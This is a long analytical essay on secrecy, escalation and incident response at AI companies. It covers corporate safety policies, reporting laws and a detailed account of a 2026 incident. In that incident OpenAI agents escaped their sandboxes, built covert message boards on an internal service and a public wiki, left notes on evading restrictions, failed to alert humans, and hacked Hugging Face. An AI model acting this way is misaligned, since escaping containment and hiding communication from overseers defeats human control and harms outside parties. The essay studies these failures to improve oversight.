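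An AI company meets some of these conditions, because its staff have one employer and can rehearse together. But an incident involving a new kind of agent behaviour is not routine, and the security engineer may never have spoken to the alignment researcher before it happens. Joint exercises can help staff get to know each other, but they can't make a new kind of incident familiar.

The evidence on ICS is also thinner than its wide adoption suggests. Jessica Jensen and William Waugh reviewed the American experience in 2014 and found that researchers still knew too little about how well the system worked and under what conditions. Agencies can rarely compare a disaster managed with ICS to a similar one managed without it. When a response goes badly, it is also hard to tell whether the system failed or the responders did not follow it.

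In an ethnographic study of disaster exercises in the Netherlands, Jeroen Wolbers and Kees Boersma (2013) found that professionals gave different meanings to information that had seemed unambiguous. They questioned the common operating picture, which designers of information systems often treat as a warehouse where responders deposit facts and others collect them with their meaning intact. They proposed thinking of it as a trading zone, where people from different professions negotiate what a piece of information means for their work.

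The live document might read "agent contained" at 2:40. The infrastructure engineer could take this to mean that the code server is off the network, the researcher that somebody has stopped every copy of the agent, and the lawyer that no data left the company. The lawyer might then tell the executive that the company has nobody to notify. The document makes this failure of judgement harder to notice because everyone has read the same words and appears to agree.

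The commander could ask each team what "contained" means for its own work and what it plans to do next. The researcher would reply that she is about to restart the other tests, and the infrastructure engineer could tell her that nobody has checked them for copies of the agent. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require telling anyone else about the incident. Wolbers and Boersma observed exercises and did not measure whether such conversations led to faster or better responses. Still, the risk of trying one is small unless the agent is still doing damage.

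## AI companies' policies and the laws that bind them

The person commanding an incident at an AI company must follow the company's existing secrecy rules. If an alignment researcher isn't cleared for the project involved, the commander may need permission before calling her. The leading companies have published a good deal about how they guard their secrets and who approves a model's release, but much less about whom they tell when a model misbehaves.

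### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had put its projects into "tents", so that only employees with clearance for a project could see its code and data. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* gives the example of the o1 model, code-named Strawberry during development. Employees working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

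According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI sped up its security changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Tents do little to stop that kind of copying but are more useful against a spy who wants to know how OpenAI trained o1. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that the measures were part of a wider security effort and that no single incident had prompted them.

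Some staff found the tents too rigid. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said more people were later getting access to what they needed without getting everything else.

That loosening can help security as well as convenience. Suppose a project has 12 secrets, and 40 colleagues outside it each need to know one of them. If the company can only admit people to the whole project, it has to make 480 disclosures when 40 would have been enough. A manager with only that option will probably admit hardly anyone. Smaller tents solve this problem when the manager knows who needs which secret, but during an incident she often doesn't.

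The reporting doesn't cover what happens to tents in an emergency. An on-call engineer might have standing access to all of them, or be able to override the restrictions in an emergency, much as hospital staff can with break-glass access. If she can do neither, she may have to wake a project leader to find out whether an agent's behaviour is normal.

### OpenAI's standing rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers the most serious risks from the company's models. If a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, OpenAI limits each employee's access to systems and data based on their job, need-to-know and operational requirements. It audits that access and may require extra approvals.

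OpenAI employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of safety leaders, though OpenAI may leave out highly sensitive information. The policy helps employees who already suspect a problem with a particular model, but it doesn't alert anyone to a problem they haven't heard about.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions and can act without the group, though the board can reverse them. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can review it on a fast track while its chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leaders. This process is better suited to planned decisions, such as whether to release a model next month, than to urgent ones, such as whether to stop an agent in the middle of the night.

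The 2025 version also gave safety drills a lower priority because OpenAI wanted to concentrate on continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. Red-teaming can reveal a weak safeguard, but it won't reveal that the on-call engineer has no phone number for the alignment team, as a drill probably would.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer than the old one but underspecified and not much of a commitment. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

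An OpenAI employee who thinks need-to-know secrecy is hiding something dangerous can turn to the company's Raising Concerns Policy. The January 2026 version encourages staff to discuss safety concerns through normal channels, but lets them go to the Compliance team or an anonymous Integrity Line at any time (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance consults experts and can pass a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. Only people with a strict need to know see what the employee reported.

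In this case need-to-know protects the person who speaks up. But it also means that two employees who each hold half of the evidence may file weak reports without learning about each other. Compliance staff are most likely to connect the reports, but the policy doesn't explain how they would assess a concern about a tent they aren't cleared for.

At OpenAI, Compliance tries to establish whether the right people are making a safety decision with enough information, but the company does not treat this review as a formal investigation. It aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but sets no such targets for safety concerns.

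OpenAI's policy lists creating or using alternative communication channels without authorisation as an example of misconduct. Incident responders who move to a private app because an agent can read the company's chat might break this rule, unless the company has approved an out-of-band channel beforehand.

### OpenAI's revised response plan

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines the company's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The response plan has procedures for deciding whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An agent that hacks its way out of a test could fall under both plans, and the outline does not establish which takes priority.

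In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a new misalignment protocol, which consists of four changes to its safety plan.

| Change | What OpenAI intends | Failure it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as trying to get around a boundary or coordinating with other agents without authorisation | An engineer sees something odd and decides it is harmless |
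| Escalation protocol | Make sure that someone assesses and passes on warnings from monitors and employees | A warning has no route to anyone with authority |
| Cross-functional owners | Specify which teams must take part in a response | Nobody thinks of calling the team that would understand the problem |
| Decision rights | Clarify who decides to pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Everyone knows about the problem and nobody acts |

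Of these changes, requiring certain teams to take part affects need-to-know the most. Normally, somebody has to think of the alignment team and then decide that it needs the information. If the plan requires that team's involvement, a manager can't leave it out without breaking the plan. However, OpenAI was still developing these changes when it announced them, and it didn't publish the complete triggers or the list of required teams.

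OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that examine models' actions and, where available, their written reasoning. When a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

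If responders had to prove that a run was dangerous before pausing it, those who were 90% sure the alarm was false would probably let it continue. OpenAI's rule requires them to pause it. If a pause costs $100,000 and a breakout costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breakout is above 1%. The rule also limits the damage from a badly chosen list of contacts, because responders who can't find anyone who understands the run have to pause it.

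OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the run. The company is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds to the alert.

It is less clear who orders a larger pause. In August 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has not said who decided to slow down. It also notes that the company split up its preparedness team in July, though the timing does not prove a connection.

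### Anthropic's 200 readers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, commits the company to giving at least 200 employees its complete Risk Reports, which cover the dangers of its models. Everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions.

A fixed minimum number of readers prevents executives from meeting the commitment by telling only a few allies. It also makes leaks more likely. At the illustrative leak rate of one person in 500, a group of 200 has a 33% chance of at least one leak. But those readers can compare Anthropic's complete report with the public one and object if the redactions hide too much.

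Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which is too infrequent to alert staff to an escaped agent the same day. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to have procedures for several kinds of incident, but the governance commitments in version 3.4 no longer include that promise. Anthropic handles some legal requirements in separate documents and may keep its incident procedures there.

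Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and make the resulting decisions about developing or releasing models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and trust must explicitly approve a decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

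Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the options must include a board member. This choice could have helped at Uber, where employees wrongly believed the security chief had informed the general counsel.

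Anthropic also restricts information. Its plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) describes as non-binding, included several clearance levels, permissions for each role and compartments for different types of asset. Access to model weights would be temporary and need more than one person's approval. The plans also included fake weights to catch thieves. A company should keep the fake weights secret from nearly everyone, but an engineer who receives an alert about them has to know what they are.

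In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must withstand. The company still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Need-to-know restrictions may make theft by employees harder, but Anthropic has not promised that they would stop a sophisticated insider.

For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic wants the whole industry to use compartments and other controls to enforce rules on how everyone at a company, including the chief executive, uses models. These compartments would limit what leaders could do, although secrecy usually gives leaders more power over their staff. Anthropic also recommends compartments that limit what AI models can sabotage. It does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't.

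### RAND's levels and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's recommendations refer to a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. The scale has five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop. RAND also roughly described the resources each attacker might have.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
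|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people for several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion |

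RAND's SL3 is not the same as Anthropic's ASL-3. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect the most dangerous models with security roughly in line with SL4.

RAND recommended storing weights in fewer places and giving fewer people access to them. This hinders incident response very little, because most responders never need to copy a model. A company could restrict access to its weights to five people and still tell 500 people about an attempted theft.

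Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it first published in 2024 and revised twice in 2025. The framework recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. Under the February 2025 version, internal councils approve a response plan when a model reaches an early-warning threshold. The company also aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The September version gave more attention to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

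### Who can stop a run

The table compares what the three companies have published.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be told | Staff cleared for a project; any employee may request a summary of test results | At least 200 staff receive complete Risk Reports; regular-clearance staff receive lightly redacted ones | Depends partly on the security level for the model |
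| Who must be told | Safety, security and research teams, for the most severe alerts | The board, about approved Risk Reports and about confirmed breaches of policy that pose a material safety risk | Internal councils, when a model reaches an early-warning threshold |
| Who can stop a run | Responders to the most severe alerts; the chief executive has the final say on larger decisions, subject to the board | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans | Councils approve response plans, but the framework names no individual |
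| What is unstated | Whether responders can enter any tent | Who joins an incident response, and who can stop a run at night | Which staff hear about an incident, and how soon |

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. For example, an intruder could use a list of on-call staff. But publishing the job title of the person who can stop a run would not make a company's weights any easier to steal.

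### Sharing, reporting and response

Other companies and governments may also need to know about an incident. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing, in addition to response and reporting, as an ongoing and generally voluntary exchange of findings, lessons and details of threats. Response, reporting and sharing each require different information. Responders may need raw logs within minutes. Lawyers preparing a report need facts that fit a legal definition, usually within days. Another company needs to know how to recognise the attack, but may not need to know which customer it affected.

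The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, which includes improving their response plans.

The Forum warns about over-sharing, which creates noise, and under-sharing, which misses people who need the information. Under-sharing can happen when nobody is responsible for receiving or acting on a type of information. A company can do both at once, as Equifax did when it sent a warning to more than 400 people but missed the developer who needed it.

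The Forum considers near misses and false alarms better suited to voluntary sharing than to formal reports. It worries that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. It also warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports when regulators expect a company to have already found the cause.

These are reasonable concerns, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests a compromise for cases where reporting would interfere with the response. The company would send a simple notice first and a fuller report after resolving the incident.

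### Legal deadlines

A company can't report an incident until the employees who found it have told the people who file reports. The main rules for AI developers set deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
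| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

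The EU periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, California's when it discovers the incident, and New York's when it determines that one has occurred. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026.

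Suppose an engineer discovers that someone has stolen a model's weights. If the news takes two days to reach her manager, two more to reach the security team, and another two to reach a lawyer, the EU's five-day limit will pass before the lawyer knows. A company that wants to limit who knows about the theft should therefore include a lawyer in the first group it tells.

The lawyer then has to decide whether the law applies. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, and Arnold and Llerena explain that it defines a critical safety incident exactly as the California and New York laws do. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

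No single team is likely to know whether an incident meets that definition. An alignment researcher can judge whether the model was deceptive, the person who designed the test knows what behaviour it was meant to elicit, and a security engineer knows which controls failed. This is another hidden profile, and the company must put the facts together before a legal deadline. A lawyer who speaks only to the security engineer could wrongly conclude that the company has nothing to report.

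Arnold and Llerena doubt that the laws clearly cover the Hugging Face hack. It caused limited financial damage and no physical injury, and it isn't obvious that the agents tried to deceive OpenAI. They mainly object that the laws make a company decide how serious an event was before it has to report it, when regulators need the reports to find that out. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced dangerous abilities or failures of safety and security, including events involving unreleased models. Even when the current laws apply, a company has to report little more than the date and a short summary.

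SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose some information when nothing has gone wrong. They must publish how they respond to critical safety incidents and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Somebody in the company therefore has to collect this information from the teams using unreleased models, even if those teams work in separate need-to-know groups, or "tents".

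### Whistleblower protections

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, the developer can't forbid her to disclose this or punish her for doing so. She may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another protected employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

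Her employer therefore can't lawfully use a tent to stop her from taking that kind of concern to a covered colleague outside it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

An infrastructure engineer who comes across a dangerous incident by chance might not count as a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower laws may still protect her. When a company tells very few people about an incident, fewer people can report it.

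New York's RAISE Act has no comparable whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. OpenAI's terms for the EU apply to current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. According to the terms, the law may protect someone who goes to the media, but only in limited circumstances, such as when authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger.

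OpenAI lets employees everywhere report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company first. But it still prohibits them from revealing trade secrets except through legally protected disclosures, and justifies this partly by the importance of its technology to US national security (OpenAI, 2026). An employee could take evidence of a dangerous incident to California's attorney general, but she could get into trouble for showing it to an independent alignment researcher.

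### The argument for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for much stricter secrecy in a series of essays in June 2024. He expected AI to far surpass human abilities by about 2030 and give the leading country a decisive military advantage. He thought China could catch up by stealing either model weights or the research methods behind them. He considered protecting the methods more urgent, because companies were already developing the ideas that future models would depend on, and their security seemed to him far too weak.

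He wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks, strict vetting of staff, research in secure rooms and rigid limits on who knew what. He thought private companies would need government help to do this. He answered the objection that secrets always get out by pointing to trading firms that protect valuable strategies even though a competitor could learn them in a short conversation.

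Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy is stronger if a few ideas give a company a long lead, because secrecy gains much less time if rivals would soon discover the same methods themselves. His account of leaving OpenAI suggests that security also depends on staff being able to speak up. He said the company had reprimanded him for giving board members a memo about its weak security, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

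### The case against secrecy inside labs

In the same month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that AI companies knew a lot about the risks of their models but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said confidentiality agreements kept the employees best placed to speak from doing so, and ordinary whistleblower laws focused on illegal conduct, which many of the risks did not involve.

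The letter asked companies to give up agreements that stop employees from criticising them over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. It said companies should be able to protect trade secrets, but asked them not to punish employees who disclosed confidential information about risks publicly after other routes had failed.

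Companies have since adopted some of this. Anthropic does not let non-disparagement clauses prevent people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI has its anonymous line, but its policy does not include a general right to go public as a last resort.

In 2025 a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research warned that a company could use its best models to speed up its own research before releasing them, while outsiders knew little about them. Models with harmful goals might sabotage the training of their successors. Even if the models worked as intended, a few people could gain enormous power before anyone else noticed.

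Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. Such a group has traditionally needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others, but AI could do much of the work those people do. Company leaders might also secretly train models to be loyal to them. Strict need-to-know rules would make this easier, since each engineer might see only a harmless-looking part of the project.

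Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and signed the 2024 letter, added in 2025 that if highly advanced AI were trained in secret, only the few experts inside the project could notice mistakes in its alignment. If the project's leaders were overconfident, no outside expert could correct them.

The two sides want to control partly different information. Aschenbrenner's argument applies mainly to weights and methods, whereas his opponents are concerned with what a model can do, how it behaves and whose instructions it follows. A company can often protect its weights and methods while telling its staff about the rest, but it can't always separate the two. For example, a transcript that shows a model deceiving its developer may also reveal how the company trained it. Even news that a model has a dangerous new ability could encourage rivals to copy it.

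One way to handle this overlap is to use outside reviewers bound to confidentiality. Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a report on a highly capable model contains significant redactions. The reviewer sees almost everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days, which is quick enough to challenge its leaders' judgement about a model but far too slow for an incident in progress.

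## What happened inside AI companies

The best-documented incident at an AI company happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI employees had come across parts of the problem three times before the attack began. In its technical report, OpenAI dates these encounters precisely enough for readers to compare what different people knew, but it seldom explains why they acted as they did.

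### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what the agents can reach. Many of the agents were supposed to stay off the internet and work alone, but they could use Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and within days the agents had a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

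Some of the later activity came from ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The table shows what staff knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team that OpenAI has not named | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response still didn't know about the board |
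| June 27 | On-call responders | A security alert came from an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5–6 | Responders and their leaders | An intruder had administrator control of Artifactory, which had crashed late on July 4 | They took it offline, rebuilt it and told its developer about a flaw |
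| July 7 | The same leaders | They believed they had fixed the problem | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 17 | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Security staff | A monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity | They began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Staff at both companies | OpenAI's agents held credentials that an attacker had taken from Hugging Face | They realised they were probably investigating the same incident |

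The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed that the agents were back on the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026).

May was probably the easiest time to act. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the main events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On June 11, about two weeks after the internal team saw the board, the company began training a new "highly persistent" model that could read the messages earlier agents had left. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a persistent internal model, apparently this one. If the team had warned the people preparing that training run, OpenAI could have closed the board before training began. By July, closing the board would not have been enough, because agents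 that had trained while it existed built another on July 8, two days after OpenAI replaced the service.

Accounts differ on how the message board was cleared during the July repair, which affects who knew about it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board, and Willison's timeline says the company deleted the messages. If staff did this deliberately, somebody on the response knew about the board. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that rebuilding the service cleared the board as a side effect. That fits better with a post by OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, which WIRED quoted in August: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Both statements come from OpenAI, so they don't independently confirm each other.

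### One attack, two investigations

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it blamed an "autonomous AI agent system." OpenAI dates its first contact with Hugging Face to July 17, while Willison dates it to July 16. The Decoder, citing Reuters and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, reports that the companies did not communicate until around July 20. Both accounts could be true if the earlier contact was a routine customer question that never reached Wolf.

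OpenAI asked as a customer, treating itself as a possible victim. Agents had taken over one of its services less than two weeks earlier, so staff had some reason to ask whether the attacker was one of OpenAI's own agents. The connection was less obvious then than it looks now, because many companies and individuals run agents and OpenAI believed it had cut off its own.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the outside account where the agents had left the files.

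This was a hidden profile split between two companies. Hugging Face knew which credentials the attacker had taken, but not whose agents had taken them. OpenAI knew that its agents held the credentials, but had not connected them to the attack. The companies did not put these facts together after a general question on July 17 about OpenAI's data, but they did within a day of a request about particular credentials. If Hugging Face had the network name by July 17, a direct question to OpenAI's security team might have worked sooner.

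After that, OpenAI expanded the response from a few specialists to teams across the company, which reported regularly to executives. By July 23 staff believed they had shut down all work with that family of internal models, but on July 29 they found one more version still in use. Even the company-wide response took nine days to find it, presumably because nobody had a complete list of what was running.

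### Which failure was it?

The public record contains no good evidence that need-to-know rules caused the delay. OpenAI doesn't describe, for example, an engineer who was refused permission to see the board or a researcher who wasn't allowed to warn the security team. It is still reasonable to ask whether secrecy played a part, because the company divides projects into tents and only a small number of staff used the internal model behind most of the intrusion. But the model was an unfinished prototype, which may be why so few people used it.

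The July 5 responders may have had the evidence, because they preserved the storage of the compromised service, where agents had been writing their notes. As far as outsiders can tell, the responders were free to read those files but had no reason to.

The May sighting looks more like a failure of escalation. A team saw the board, but about six weeks later the leaders of the response didn't know it existed. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and its revised response plan is meant to fix them. But the company has not explained whether the team tried to report what it saw, didn't know where to report it, or thought it unimportant. If the team misjudged the board's importance, a better reporting line would have helped only if the rules had required the team to use it.

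WIRED concluded from OpenAI's report that the news apparently did not reach the appropriate leaders. When the magazine asked why, a spokesperson repeated that in hindsight the company could have responded earlier. So WIRED's account is a reasonable inference from the dates, but it includes no testimony from the staff who knew.

The main failure on June 27 was misjudgement. The responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym and knew about the message board and that agents were using the service to move around the network. They had enough information to be worried. They may have thought that agents taking a hacking test would do some hacking. If so, five more security engineers might have reached the same conclusion from the same alert.

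An evaluation specialist who knew ExploitGym well and saw the agents' board could have asked why they were putting so much effort into tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and where they were looking for answers. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the test's 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the Hugging Face incident came from those 198. According to Fortune (2026), the experts who built the test had suspected that a few tasks might be impossible.

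Both kinds of failure occurred on July 5. On-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the leaders of the new investigation didn't know about it. Searching recent incidents for "Artifactory" would probably have revealed the connection. The leaders also settled on too narrow an explanation. They treated the outage as a break-in through a software flaw, closed the flaw and restarted the tests. Stuckey has since written that their theory that day was "wildly different" from what the company now knows.

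If three groups judge a problem independently and each has a 60% chance of recognising it, they will all miss it about 6% of the time. That could have happened here by chance, but it is more likely that the groups shared an assumption, perhaps that odd behaviour during a test is part of the test. One incident can't show which explanation is right, but a company that suspects a shared assumption should add a different kind of specialist to the next response.

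### Agents that raised no alarm

The agents had far more information about the message board than the staff did. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful of agents, among roughly 1,200, that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

Some agents declined to take part. One noted in its written reasoning that others were breaking into Hugging Face, called this "clearly unethical" and left the board. Its refusal limited its own part in the harm, but it didn't alert a human.

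OpenAI is now training models to identify broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely. A company could also give each agent a simple way to report other agents. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of sending a report, at least one report would be almost certain if they decided independently, but these agents read the same board and influenced one another. Staff would also have to deal with many trivial or mistaken reports. Still, the June 27 responders might have judged the run differently if an agent inside it had objected.

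### Gaps in the published record

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap for anyone studying secrecy, because OpenAI has published the dates of decisions without the notes that would help explain them. For example, the on-call responder's notes from June 27 might show whether she misjudged the board as harmless or couldn't find out who owned the test.

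*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work by three outside researchers at OpenAI's offices. The researchers report that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But they studied the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13, which leaves out both the May sighting and the days in July when the two companies discovered they were working on the same case.

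OpenAI writes that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors with the hindsight of the investigation, so they are likely to do well on this incident and might do worse on a new kind of behaviour. A page also helps only if the person who receives it believes it. The June 27 alert did reach responders, so OpenAI's new rule that a run must be paused unless responders can show the alarm is false may matter as much as the monitors.

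### Warnings that reached the top

Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times, which saw the employees' emails, reported the exchange in September 2026. The Straits Times also ran the story, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and Marcus (2026) reproduces its opening in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

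These employees had found a way to reach people with authority and had warned them. The executives may have misunderstood the danger, or they may have understood it and decided that the schedule mattered more. Sharing information more widely does little to prevent that kind of decision. A company would need someone outside the release team who could delay a test.

Executives at a large AI company probably receive many warnings, and the press is most likely to hear about one that came true. But OpenAI has since acknowledged that its reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations in the Hugging Face incident. The employees seem to have identified a real gap, even if they couldn't have predicted how agents would use it.

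*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, adds that employees said Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made most everyday security decisions. A company spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. The existence of those channels doesn't contradict the employees' complaint, which was about what happened after they wrote.

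There were other early signs. According to The Decoder, Reuters reported that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents took over Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. OpenAI's technical report includes activity on Hugging Face on May 26, but the company has found no evidence connecting it to the July attack. The unnamed internal team saw agents on the internet around the same time. If its members also saw where the agents were going, they had a reason to contact Hugging Face nearly two months before the break-in.

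OpenAI later fired safety employees who had been involved in investigating the hack. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The firings don't prove that the company punished anyone for what they had found, but colleagues who suspect that it did may be less willing to report anything odd they see.

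### The German wiki

Agents also used DseWiki as a message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). DseWiki is a German wiki about programming that had little other activity and no connection to OpenAI.

Willison dates the first posts to May 24. A human moderator noticed them on June 2 and cleaned them up as spam. On June 16 activity rose sharply, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a final burst on July 1 and 2.

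Unnamed sources told Reuters that people at OpenAI kept knowledge of the wiki quiet and that there was legal resistance to a wider investigation. OpenAI denied the claim about its lawyers, which is an important part of the account. Of all the reports about the company's 2026 incidents, this one comes closest to an allegation that someone deliberately withheld information from staff who could have used it.

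If staff knew about the wiki in June and kept quiet, the June 27 and July 5 responders may have lacked a useful precedent. Anyone who had just seen agents fill a public website with messages to each other would probably have taken a second message board more seriously. Any resistance to a wider investigation after July would have come too late to affect the response, but it could have kept the company from finding similar cases.

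The date OpenAI first learned about the wiki is therefore important. Activity fell to zero on June 22, and Willison presumes this was because the company shut the agents down. If so, someone there knew about the wiki five days before responders decided the ExploitGym run could continue. But the runs may instead have ended on schedule, with nobody at OpenAI aware of what the agents had posted.

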